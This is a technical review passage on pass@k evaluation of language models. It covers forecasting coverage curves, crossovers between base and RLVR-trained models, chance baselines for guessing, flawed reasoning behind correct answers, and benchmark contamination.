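In attempts to make models comply with harmful requests, the failure rate for Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. This exception supports the explanation, because every request had succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of very hard cases.

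The explanation also suggests a way to forecast pass@k. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a flexible distribution to the problems' success rates and use it to simulate pass@k. They know how many problems had no successes but not how p varies among them, so they require the fitted distribution to put about the right share of problems below 1/n. On synthetic data with a known exponent b, their estimate had about a tenth of the relative error of an estimate made by fitting a line to the coverage curve on logarithmic axes. However, they assume how p varies below 1/n when they choose the type of distribution. Singh and Singh construct pairs of distributions that produce identical counts but have different exponents, so the counts alone cannot determine b.

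### Beta-binomial forecasts and adaptive sampling

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticize both kinds of fit in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. Ordinary regression assumes independent errors of equal size, but the errors along a coverage curve are correlated and vary in size with k. A power law may hold only at large k, so a line fitted at small k could have the wrong slope. They also find that Schaeffer and colleagues' procedure, which sorts success rates into bins before fitting, puts too many problems near p = 0 and so underestimates pass@k at large k.

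Their own method resembles the beta mixture of Tironi and colleagues, but it uses a single beta distribution and also decides which problems to sample. It assumes that attempts at a problem are independent and has three steps:

1. Spend the sampling budget one attempt at a time, always on the problem with the fewest successes so far. If several are tied, choose the one with the fewest attempts.
2. Find the beta distribution that makes the observed counts most likely. The number of attempts can differ between problems.
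3. Average 1 − (1 − p)^k over that distribution.

The first step concentrates samples on hard problems because those problems determine pass@k at large k. Whether a problem has p = 0.25 or 0.75 makes almost no difference to pass@1,000.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on published sets of 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics, programming and harmful requests. With total budgets of up to 10,000 samples, or roughly 80 per problem, its predictions were closer to the measured pass@k than those of the earlier methods across the models and datasets, and for some models the mean squared error was less than a tenth as large. The comparison with regression is less informative than it looks, because the regression they describe makes coverage itself proportional to a power of k. It can therefore predict coverage above 100%, and often did. The formula Brown and colleagues fitted cannot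 exceed 100% when a is negative.

In a synthetic test with 64 problems and 256 samples in total, the method predicted pass@1,000 with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 points for the binned fit with equal sampling. But the problems' success probabilities were drawn from a uniform distribution, which is a beta distribution, so the method's main assumption was exactly true. On the real datasets, Kazdan and colleagues had difficulty separating the benefit of adaptive sampling from that of the new fit.

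Singh and Singh tested the beta assumption separately from adaptive sampling by fitting a beta distribution to the counts expected from 64 samples per problem. The fit predicted a pass@1,000 of 91.3% on MATH with the 8B model, where the full data gave 93.4%, and 27.7% on CodeContests, where the full data gave 31.9%. On GSM8K the prediction was off by only 0.2 points, but it underestimated the share of unsolved problems by a factor of about 200, because a smooth distribution fitted to many easy problems missed the one hard problem. An error of 0.2 points is harmless in a forecast of overall coverage, but claims about which problems are beyond a model depend on the few hard problems that such a fit can miss.

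The beta distribution never gives a positive share of problems a success probability of exactly zero, so its forecast always approaches 100% as k grows. In the RLVR debate, that forecast is therefore not evidence that a base model would eventually solve every problem. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version that allows some problems to be impossible, but finite samples cannot distinguish p = 0 from a sufficiently small positive p.

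### Forecasting which model ends up ahead

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested an extrapolation of this kind on base and trained models. Yang trained four models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and a fifth with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. Each model generated 256 samples on each of 3,000 problems. Yang used these results to estimate the joint distribution of success probabilities before and after training, without assuming a particular curve, and recorded predictions for larger k. The models then generated 4,096 new samples on each of the 700 hardest problems.

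The predictions were good near k = 256. They put the four crossovers between k = 196 and k = 321, and the measured ones were between 178 and 234. At k = 4,096, the 90% prediction intervals contained all the measured differences but were about 6 points wide, roughly ten times the size of the differences. The central predictions had the wrong sign for two models. They put one GRPO model 1.2 points ahead of the base model, but it was 0.3 points behind. The fine-tuned model was 0.8 points ahead, compared with a prediction of 0.3 points behind.

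Yang explains the loss of accuracy with two problems, one that the model solves with probability 0.001 per sample and one with probability 0.00001. For each, the chance of no successes in 256 samples is above 77%. With 4,096 samples, the chance of at least one success is 98% for the first problem and 4% for the second. In the new samples, all four GRPO models were still behind the base model at k = 4,096, by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, though the 95% confidence band for each difference included zero.

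The AIME24 results from Yue and colleagues are even less conclusive. With 1,024 samples per problem, Qwen2.5-7B failed to solve 7 of the 30 problems and its RL-trained version failed to solve 11. Singh and Singh show that if a share z of problems has no success in n samples, pass@k for a larger k lies between 1 − z and 1 − z^(k/n). The lower limit applies if the unsolved problems are impossible for the model, and the upper limit if all problems are equally hard. If z is taken to be the observed share, pass@10,240 lies between 77% and almost 100% for the base model and between 63% and almost 100% for the RL-trained one. The full success counts would narrow these ranges, but the numbers of unsolved problems don't determine which model would be ahead with ten times as many samples.

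Showing that a base model would catch up with more samples therefore requires drawing those samples. Wu and colleagues compared an RL-trained model, ProRL, with its starting model on generated reasoning puzzles. On one set of graph-coloring problems, single-attempt accuracy was 12% for the starting model and 96% for ProRL, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, ProRL was still ahead at the largest k tested. The starting model might catch up on those tasks at a larger k, but that k could be too large to run in practice.

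No finite number of failures can prove that the base model can never solve a problem, because that would require its success probability per sample, p, to be exactly zero. Researchers can instead give an upper bound on p. For a single problem, they need about 30,000 samples without a success to rule out p above 0.0001 with 95% confidence. The same standard applies to problems that a model seems to have lost the ability to solve through RLVR, since the RL-trained model's failures also come from a limited number of samples.

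## Lucky guesses when there are few possible answers

If a verifier checks only the final answer, a problem counts as solved when any of the k samples ends in the right answer, even if the model guessed it. How often guessing solves a problem depends largely on the answer space, the set of final answers that the problem could plausibly have.

### The chance baseline

Suppose a problem has m possible answers and a guesser picks one at random. The success probability p is then 1/m, so the guesser's pass@k is

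1 − (1 − 1/m)^k.

The table gives this chance in percent.

| Possible answers (m) | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 30 | 3.3 | 41.9 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 12.0 | 64.1 |

On four-option questions, 16 random guesses per question are enough to score 99%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the last row applies to them. With 1,024 attempts per problem, random guessing would solve about 19 of the 30 AIME24 problems on average. In the tests by Yue and colleagues, the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B solved the same number, and the base model solved four more.

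The RL-trained model wasn't necessarily guessing. A random guesser spreads its attempts evenly over all 1,000 answers, but a model often repeats the same few, so it may get far fewer lucky hits than the formula predicts on problems it can't solve. Still, the number of problems solved at k = 1,024 doesn't rule out luck.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a rubric for rating how easy a benchmark is to guess, with a suggested pass rate of 10% from guessing as the line between a minimal and a moderate problem. By that standard, AIME is safe for a single attempt, but the pass rate from random guessing exceeds 10% at k = 106. Researchers who use pass@k need to apply this check at the largest k they report.

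The second row of the table matches a task that Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) used in *Beyond Pass@k*. The task comes from OMEGA, a collection of automatically generated mathematics problems, and asks for probabilities. The answers in the test set take only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model for RLVR in this experiment, solved every problem within 8,192 (2^13) attempts, but random guessing among the 30 values would be expected to solve 99% of the problems within 136 attempts. The perfect score is therefore no evidence that the model can work out the probabilities, or that it can't. Dragoi and colleagues argue that pass@k at large k mixes ability with chance, and they propose counting only problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts.

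### Common answers and lists of guesses

The formula assumes that all answers are equally likely. In real benchmarks, some answers are much more common than others, so a guesser who knows the common ones can do better than the formula predicts.

In a hypothetical benchmark with 1,000 possible answers, half of the problems have one of 20 equally common answers. Twenty random guesses from the whole answer space would solve about 2% of the problems. Twenty random guesses from the common answers would solve 32%, and trying each common answer once would solve 50%.

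The list does better than random guessing from the same 20 answers because random guesses repeat. Twenty independent draws from 20 answers include only about 13 different ones on average. A language model's samples are also independent draws, so k samples usually contain far fewer than k different answers. Among all sets of k guesses that ignore the question, the k most common answers have the highest coverage.

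### Guessing without reading the question

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, used a list of this kind to re-examine the results of Brown and colleagues. Brown and colleagues had found that Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. One could take this to mean that even very small models have a large hidden ability in mathematics.

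Yona and colleagues compared three ways of producing k answers to each problem:

- **Sampling.** The model generates all k answers. They estimated its pass@k from 1,000 samples per problem.
- **Enumeration.** The k answers are the most frequent ones in the benchmark's training set. They are the same for every test problem, and nothing reads the question.
- **Mixture.** The model generates the first 1, 5 or 10 answers, and the rest come from the list.

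They used the same 128 MATH problems as Brown and colleagues. The most frequent answers in the training set are 2, 1, 3, 6 and 5, and 85 of the top 100 are integers.

The list outperformed all eight Pythia models. With 1,000 guesses it solved 73% of the problems, more than Pythia-160M solved with 10,000 samples. High coverage from a Pythia model on MATH is thus very weak evidence of mathematical ability. Yona and colleagues also read ten outputs with correct answers from Pythia-12B, the largest of the eight, and found faulty reasoning in nine. Guessing is also consistent with the Pythia models solving no problems on CodeContests, where a solution is a whole program that has to pass tests.

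The larger Llama models did better than the list. The table gives coverage in percent at k = 1,000.

| Model | Sampling | Ten samples, then the list | List only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 94 | 87 | 73 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 97 | 91 | 73 |

To show how much sampling adds to guessing, Yona and colleagues define a normalized coverage:

(model's coverage − list's coverage) / (1 − list's coverage).

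This score is 0 if the model matches the list of common answers, 1 if it solves every problem, and negative if it does worse than the list. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct at k = 1,000, the score is (0.97 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73), or 0.89. The model solves most of the problems that the list misses, so guessing common answers can't explain its high coverage.

The mixture results are harder to interpret. Replacing 990 of the 70B model's 1,000 samples with entries from the list lowers its score by only 6 points, or about eight problems. At k = 100, the 8B model's score doesn't change to the nearest percent. Yona and colleagues suspect that a model either knows the answer and needs only a few samples, or can't do much better than informed guessing.

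The comparison doesn't establish this, because the list and the model can reach the same answer in different ways. If the correct answer to a problem is 12, the list contains it whether the model found 12 by luck or through a valid derivation that it produces once in 200 attempts. The result shows that guessing could account for most of the gains after the first ten samples, but finding out whether it does requires examining the samples.

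Yona and colleagues repeated the test on 128 questions from EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions about people, places and other entities. The models answered without a chain of thought, and the list for each question came from training questions about the same type of fact. At large k, the list outperformed all four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro. The dataset covers 24 types of fact, which have between 52 and 9,608 different training answers each. For Gemini Flash, the list did better than the model on the types with the fewest answers and worse on those with the most.

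### Is the list a fair baseline?

The list is based on counts of the answers in the training set, which a test-taker normally wouldn't have. To check how much this matters, Yona and colleagues listed the positive integers in order instead. On MATH, this did about as well as the training-set list up to roughly k = 100. Beyond that, the training-set list did better because it also contains common fractions and negative numbers. The advantage at small k therefore requires only the knowledge that answers to mathematics problems tend to be small whole numbers, which a language model could easily have learned from its training text.

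At k = 1,000, the objection is stronger. The list is then hard to beat, both because of the answers it contains and because it never repeats one. A model that drew its answers at random from the same training-set frequencies would score below the list. So could a model that sometimes reasons correctly, if it keeps repeating the same wrong answers on the other problems. A negative normalized coverage therefore shows that the model could have got its score without any ability, but doesn't show that it has none.

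Uniform guessing is also an imperfect baseline, because a model that reads the question can often narrow down the answers. If it works out that an AIME answer must be a multiple of 50, only 20 candidates remain, and a random guess among them is right 5% of the time, 50 times as often as a blind guess. A correct guess then depends on some correct reasoning, but the model hasn't solved the problem. A model can also do worse than chance if a tempting mistake leads it to the same wrong answer nearly every time.

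### Multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice question has a known number of options, m, so we can test whether a model does better on it than the 1/m expected from random guessing. Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, call a question solvable for a model if the model's probability of answering it correctly, p, is higher than 1/m. They start from a uniform prior for p. After c correct answers in n samples, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + c and 1 + n − c, and the probability that the question is solvable is the share of that distribution above 1/m.

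When a model answers a five-option question 32 times, three correct answers give an 8% probability that the question is solvable. Six correct answers, close to the number expected from guessing, give 50%, and ten give 95%. Pass@32 counts the question as solved in all three cases.

Schumann and Riezler compared these probabilities with the models' written reasoning on AQuA, a set of five-option mathematics questions. They grouped the questions by how many of 32 samples from Llama 3 models were correct. Across the groups, the estimated probability that a question was solvable closely followed the share of questions for which another language model judged at least one chain of thought sound. This suggests that when a model answers one of these questions correctly less often than chance, its few correct answers are usually guesses.

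The method can still mislead. A model can beat 1/m by ruling out two implausible options and guessing among the rest. It can also fall below 1/m on a question it occasionally solves properly, if a wrong option is attractive enough.

Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving multiple-choice questions out of pass@k comparisons. *MaP* (2025), a paper on evaluating models during pretraining, used a rank correlation to measure how consistently scores rise during training. On GSM8K, whose answers are numbers, the correlation was 0.50 for pass@1 and 0.72 for pass@16. On CMMLU, a Chinese multiple-choice benchmark, it fell from 0.50 for pass@1 to 0.30 for pass@4. The paper recommends pass@k only for tasks where the model has to produce its own answer.

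*INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also excludes purely multiple-choice benchmarks from its pass@k curves, on the grounds that guessing inflates the scores. It compares a Qwen3 base model with a version trained on questions that another copy of the model wrote. On four mathematics benchmarks with open answers, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 128. On BBEH, a set of general reasoning tasks with a fairly broad answer space, the base model overtook it at k = 4. A crossover can therefore occur even after the most easily guessed questions are excluded, though BBEH has a mixture of answer types.

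Not every paper follows this practice. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) limits k to 32 but includes GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions have four options each. Random guessing would score 99.99% at k = 32. A model scores less than that only if it keeps choosing the same wrong options, so a higher pass@32 could mean only that its choices have become more varied.

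### Removing guessable AIME problems

To limit lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their two benchmarks with images and tried to filter out the AIME24 problems that are easy to guess. They told Qwen2.5-7B to answer the AIME24 problems without any chain of thought and sampled its answers repeatedly. They removed a problem as guessable if some of these direct answers were correct, but fewer than about 5%. They kept problems with a high rate of correct direct answers, assuming the model could also solve those by valid reasoning.

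Eighteen of the 30 problems remained. On these, the curves of the base and RL-trained models followed a pattern similar to that on the full set. This supports their interpretation, especially since the filter removed problems that the base model in particular could guess.

The filter is a heuristic, as they acknowledge, and it can miss problems whose answers the model rarely guesses. If the model guessed an answer correctly once in 1,000 attempts, a filter using 100 direct answers would miss that problem 90% of the time. The model would then have a 64% chance of guessing the answer at least once in the main test's 1,024 samples. With only 18 problems, the results are also very noisy. When the number of samples equals k, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores can be as large as 17 points. The filtered curves make it less likely that a few easily guessed problems caused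 the crossover, but they don't rule out some effect from guessing.

### Guessing when two models are compared

The dispute over RLVR concerns the difference between two models, and both of them can guess. Luck doesn't necessarily cancel out, because the models can have different chances of guessing each answer, depending on how varied their answers are.

In another invented benchmark, both models can solve the same half of the problems by reasoning, and neither can solve the other half that way. On the solvable half, the base model succeeds in 20% of attempts and the RL-trained model in 80%. On the other half, the base model's answers vary enough that 1% of its attempts are correct by luck. The RL-trained model mostly repeats a few wrong answers, so only 0.1% of its attempts are correct.

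| k | Base model, pass@k (%) | RL-trained model, pass@k (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 40.1 |
| 16 | 56.0 | 50.8 |
| 128 | 86.2 | 56.0 |
| 1,024 | 100.0 | 82.1 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The curves cross at k = 11, and at k = 128 the base model is 30 points ahead, although the two models can solve exactly the same problems. By k = 10,000 the gap has closed again because both models have guessed every answer. Guessing distorts a comparison most at values of k where one model has guessed most of the answers and the other has not. With four options, that range ends after a few dozen attempts unless a model hardly ever changes its answer. If the answers are long algebraic expressions, lucky guesses may be too rare to distort the comparison at any k.

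Yona and colleagues' normalized coverage does not correct for this, because it subtracts the same baseline from both models' coverage and divides both results by the same number. The model that was ahead stays ahead, and the crossover remains at the same k. Normalized coverage works well for judging a single model against guessing, but it can't show which of two models benefits more from luck.

There is good evidence that RLVR makes answers less varied. A common measure is answer-level entropy, which *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) defines as −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of a model's samples for a problem that end in the j-th distinct answer. It is zero if every sample gives the same answer and rises as the samples spread over more answers. Wu and colleagues found that answer-level entropy fell after RLVR in every model they tested. For DAPO-32B, it fell from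 1.61 to 0.61 while average accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.3%. With natural logarithms, that drop in entropy is like going from five equally likely answers to about two.

Part of that fall occurs because the models are right more often, and correct samples all share one answer. The average doesn't show how varied the answers remain on problems a model rarely solves, which are the ones that matter at large k. Both the starting models and the RL-trained ones gave more varied answers on AIME24 and Minerva than on the easier AMC23 and MATH500, so the harder benchmarks offer more opportunity for lucky guesses.

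Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and sorted 3,000 problems by the base model's success probability. The largest losses were on problems that the base model solved in about 0.2% to 10% of attempts, where pass@256 fell by 39 points and entropy fell to 19% of the base model's level. The size of the effect is uncertain because Zhou's counts of lost problems are hard to reconcile, with 654 in this group but 201 across all groups.

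Zhou interprets the losses as rare correct solutions that training has made even rarer. But a random guess among 10 to 500 equally likely answers would also be right between 0.2% and 10% of the time. The study didn't control for guessing, so some of the lost solutions may have been lucky answers. The data fit both explanations because varied reasoning and varied guessing both produce varied answers.

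The OMEGA experiments hint at how much guessing can matter. On test problems that differed from the training problems, the base model had much higher coverage than the RL-trained models at large k. But its coverage dropped sharply when a problem counted only if the model solved it in at least 2.5% of attempts. If these problems also have about 30 possible answers, random guessing would succeed 3.3% of the time, so most of the base model's lead would have come from problems on which it did no better than chance.

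### Reporting a chance-corrected curve

The simplest safeguard is to plot a guessing baseline next to the models' curves, at the same values of k. If a problem has a known set of m possible answers, its baseline is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k, and the benchmark's baseline is the average over problems. If the possible answers aren't known, a list of common answers from a training set can be used instead, as long as readers can see where the list came from.

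It is important to average scores across the benchmark before normalizing them for guessing. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on the audiovisual arts, instead corrects each single-answer question separately because the number of options varies. It scores a question with K options as (a − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This works for a single attempt, but with 16 attempts at a four-option question the baseline is 0.99, so a question that the model never gets right would score about −99 and cancel out 99 solved ones. Normalizing the benchmark averages avoids such extreme scores in most cases, but it still magnifies noise. With a baseline of 73%, every point of error in a model's coverage becomes 3.7 points of error in normalized coverage. The curve should stop once the baseline is close to 100%, because coverage then has almost no room to rise above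 it.

Comparing two models requires a separate baseline for each. One way is to check each model's samples for one problem against the correct answers to the other problems. Suppose a model's 1,024 answers to one AIME24 problem include the correct answers to 3 of the other 29. Its samples then include an unrelated problem's answer about 10% of the time, far below the 64% expected from uniform guessing. Averaging this rate over all the problems at each k gives the model's baseline. The baseline is higher for a model with more varied answers, so correcting for it can move the crossover. This method needs no new samples, but it misses guesses that the model has narrowed down by reading the question, so it tends to underestimate luck.

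Researchers can also report how many samples were correct on each problem. A uniform guesser has a 64% chance of getting an AIME problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts, but only a 2% chance of getting it right four or more times. Blind guessing is therefore a serious explanation for a base model's lead at k = 1,024 if the lead comes mostly from problems with a single correct sample, but not if most of those problems have ten or more.

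## Right answers reached through flawed or recalled reasoning

Blind guessing is very unlikely to produce ten correct samples for one AIME problem, but all ten could contain the same reasoning mistake, or the model could have seen the answer during pretraining. Researchers call an output with a correct final answer but wrong reasoning a false positive, and they look for false positives by reading the chains of thought.

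### What reading the samples can show

Papers on pass@k often run together three questions about correct answers:

- What share of them have sound reasoning?
- Does a given problem have at least one sound solution among its samples?
- Did the written reasoning actually produce the answer?

A model can produce a sound solution to every problem even if few of its correct answers come from sound reasoning. Suppose that on one problem, 3.6% of a model's samples reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and 0.4% through sound reasoning. Out of 1,024 samples, about 41 are correct, and only about four of those are sound. Yet the chance of getting at least one sound solution is 98%, compared with 40% for 128 samples.

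The share of correct samples with sound reasoning can be much higher than the share of solved problems with at least one sound solution. Suppose a model has 900 correct samples on an easy problem, all with sound reasoning, and three on a hard problem, all with faulty reasoning. Then 99.7% of its correct samples have sound reasoning, but half of the problems counted as solved have no sound solution.

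For a claim about latent capability, the existence of a sound solution matters most, because it shows that the model can produce one. The share of correct samples with sound reasoning matters more for training, since RLVR rewards all 41 correct samples equally. Neither shows whether the written steps led to the answer, because the model could have reached it another way and written steps to fit.

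### What human readers found

Three of the studies already discussed include readings of this kind, and a newer one covers much stronger models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write one solution to each of 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Physicists read 174 of the 237 solutions, AI models debated all 237, and the lead author settled the disagreements.

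| Study | Model and problems | Correct outputs examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 105, three for each of 35 problems | 96 outputs sound |
| Yona and colleagues | Pythia-12B, MATH | 10 | 1 output sound |
| Yue and colleagues | Base model, GSM8K | All those on 25 rarely solved problems | Sound solution for 24 problems |
| Yue and colleagues | RL-trained model, GSM8K | All those on 25 rarely solved problems | Sound solution for 23 problems |
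| Yue and colleagues | Base model, AIME24 | All those on 7 rarely solved problems | Sound solution for 5 of 6, with one unclear case left out |
| Yue and colleagues | RL-trained model, AIME24 | All those on 6 rarely solved problems | Sound solution for 4 problems |
| Yue and colleagues | Vision model before and after RLVR, mathematics with images | Those on 8 rarely solved problems for each model | Sound solution for 7 problems each |
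| Yeadon and colleagues | Three frontier models, physics | 154 | 130 outputs without a false step |

"Rarely solved" means that the model was right in fewer than 5% of its attempts, but at least once.

The results look contradictory partly because the studies used different measures. Brown, Yona and Yeadon and their colleagues counted sound outputs, while Yue and colleagues counted problems with at least one sound output. Even Pythia-12B might do well on Yue's measure. If a tenth of its correct outputs were sound on every problem, a problem with 30 correct outputs would have a 96% chance of including a sound one. But its sound solutions are probably concentrated on easy problems. The one solution that holds up multiplies a speed of 9 m/s by a time of 12 seconds.

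Most of Pythia's other nine solutions are nonsense. In one problem, two cyclists ride towards each other from 13 miles apart, and the question is how far the second has ridden when they meet. Pythia obtained the equation 10 = 4x, wrongly solved it as x = 5, and was marked correct because the answer is 5 miles. The only error in another of the nine is writing √27 instead of √26, which is harmless because the calculation rounds either one down to 5.

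In the GSM8K sample, the reasoning was less reliable on problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct seldom solved. All 30 outputs were sound on problems it solved more than 75% of the time, but only 11 of 15 were sound on problems it solved at most 10% of the time. Three of the other four were for a single problem and matched a wrong answer in the answer key. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, so the problem counted towards the smaller model's coverage but not the larger one's.

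The AIME24 row matters most for the RLVR dispute. Yue and colleagues read these solutions after removing the problems they considered easy to guess. If problems without a sound solution are discarded, the base model loses one or two problems, depending on how the unclear case is judged, and the RL-trained model loses two. On GSM8K, the base model loses one and the RL-trained model loses two. Faulty reasoning therefore does not explain the base model's lead at large k in these samples.

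The samples are very small, though. If the problems had been selected at random, 5 out of 6 would be compatible with a true share from 36% to over 99%, and 4 out of 6 with a share from 22% to 96%. But the problems were chosen because they were rarely solved. GSM8K also consists of grade-school problems, so its results may not carry over to olympiad mathematics.

Readers also disagree about errors in reasoning. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. Yeadon and colleagues warn that knowing the reference answer can make it easier to miss subtle errors in solutions with the right final answer.

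### Kinds of error

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions that Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models wrote for problems from MATH, Omni-MATH and three years of AIME. They sorted the errors into four types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example with a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in reasoning | The solution leaves out essential steps | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct describes how to solve an AIME counting problem, calculates nothing and answers 245 |
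| Logical error | It misuses a theorem, contradicts itself or makes an unjustified assumption | The model assumes a polynomial's values at three points without explaining why they give the maximum |
| Calculation error | The arithmetic or algebra is wrong | The model puts ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 at 3.318 instead of 3.847, but needs only the whole-number part |
| Conceptual error | It misreads the problem or a concept | The model makes a tower of powers far too short, but the last digit is the same |

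The annotators could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer. The cube-root mistake didn't affect the answer either, yet it appears as an example of a false positive, so deciding which errors are minor is partly a matter of judgment.

The measured rate of flawed reasoning can depend heavily on which errors count. Yeadon and colleagues found a false step in 24 of the 154 correct physics solutions, or 16%. Eight of these errors occurred in an exploratory branch or were repaired later, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that left the conclusion intact. Only two solutions, or about 1%, depended on a faulty argument. One of the two answered a question that was partly about whether a violin's resonance frequency moves up or down when a mute is attached. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but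 the frequency also goes down.

That 1% comes from frontier models answering each question once. The rare correct answers from weaker models, which drive pass@k at large k, may rest on much less sound reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that the share of false positives among correct answers rose with benchmark difficulty and was higher for general models than for mathematical ones. On AIME, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a higher share than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters, mainly because the Llama model skipped steps and made logical errors more often.

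They compared automatic accuracy, which checks only the final answer, with manual accuracy, which also requires a human reader to judge the solution correct. For example, if 60% of answers are right but a fifth of those come from flawed solutions, manual accuracy is 48%. Both kinds of accuracy generally rose as the models drew more samples, but the gap between them persisted.

The gap between automatic and manual accuracy was largest for pass@N, the paper's name for pass@k. In best-of-N, a separate scoring model picks one of the N samples. Pass@N beat best-of-N by a wide margin in automatic accuracy, but by a much smaller one in manual accuracy.

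Occasional errors that lead to the right answer inflate pass@N more as N grows, as lucky guesses do, because pass@N needs only one matching answer. Drawing more samples also adds harder problems to those counted as solved, and these false positives are more common on harder problems. But a false positive makes pass@N overstate a model's true coverage only if none of the model's other correct answers to that problem comes from sound reasoning.

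Wang and colleagues didn't test models trained to write long chains of thought, and their reading covered at most 100 problems per benchmark. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classified errors in a larger set of 680 solutions to 170 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the error categories, and people then checked and extended them. The annotators discarded any solution beyond their expertise, which probably left out some of the hardest problems.

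### The Aimeville problem

Yue and colleagues print two solutions by Qwen2.5-7B as evidence that the base model can reason. They selected both by hand from 2,048 samples on the hardest AIME24 questions and labeled them correct. One of them shows how hard it can be to classify a solution.

In the problem, Aimeville has 900 residents. Of these, 195 have a diamond ring, 367 have golf clubs, 562 have a garden spade, and everyone has candy hearts. In total, 437 people have exactly two of the four items, and another 234 have exactly three. The question is how many have all four.

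Let X be that number. Adding up the owners of each item counts a resident with two items twice, one with three items three times and one with all four items four times. Subtracting the extra counts leaves the number of residents:

900 = (195 + 367 + 562 + 900) − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3X.

The sum in brackets is 2,024, and 437 + 468 is 905. So 900 = 1,119 − 3X, and X = 73.

Qwen2.5-7B wrote this equation at the start, but then made a series of mistakes:

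1. It added the four ownership figures to 1,717 and found that 3X = −88. It noted that a number of residents cannot be negative and started again.
2. It now added the figures to 1,924, correctly used 905 for the residents with two or three items, and combined the result with a wrong equation. This led to 900 = 1,924, which it rejected.
3. In another equation, it added 437 and 468 to 805. It then went back to its original equation, subtracted 805 from 1,924 to get 1,119, and found X = 73.

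Both numbers in the last subtraction are 100 too low, so the errors cancel. With only the first error, X would have been 39⅔, and with only the second, 106⅓.

The solution shows some skill. The main difficulty of the problem is setting up the equation, and the model had it right from the beginning. It also recognized two impossible results. Solving its first equation with a calculator would have given 73.

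The solution also involves luck, because the final calculation comes out right only when two errors offset each other. Each error drops a hundred when carrying, which is a common slip, so the coincidence is less unlikely than it looks. A model that rejects impossible results and tries again will also tend to stop when its errors happen to give a plausible whole number. By a strict standard, the solution is a false positive, but it is much better evidence of mathematical ability than Pythia's answer to the cycling problem.

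A third possibility is that the model remembered the answer. AIME24 came out months before Qwen2.5, and a model that had memorized 73 might have been biased towards numbers that lead to it. There is weak evidence against this in the text, where the model wrote 1,924 and 805 before the final calculation, which only repeated them.

Changing the problem would make a better test. If 434 residents instead of 437 owned exactly two things, the answer would be 74. A model that used the method would sometimes find 74, while one that recalled the original answer would keep giving 73.

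The other printed solution is much cleaner. It counts the ways to fill a grid of six digits so that the rows and columns have given sums, reduces the conditions to a + b + c = 8, and correctly finds 45 solutions. It doesn't explain why no digit carries over in the row addition. A strict reader might call this a gap, but the missing argument is short. Since Yue and colleagues also accepted the Aimeville solution, they may have used a fairly lenient standard when counting sound solutions. A stricter reader would lower those counts only for problems where no sampled solution was better.

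### Answers remembered from pretraining

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test problems or their answers. A large answer space makes lucky guesses less likely, but it doesn't protect pass@k from contamination, because a model can memorize a long expression as well as a small number.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for contamination by showing models only the beginning of each problem and checking whether they reproduced the rest word for word. The models chose the most probable token at every step. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the model reproduced the remaining text exactly after seeing the first 60%.

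| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Qwen models completed many of the older problems but none of those from 2025, which appeared after the models were released. Qwen2.5-7B, the model behind the Aimeville solution, completed four of the 30 AIME24 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of each problem's text, compared with 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B.

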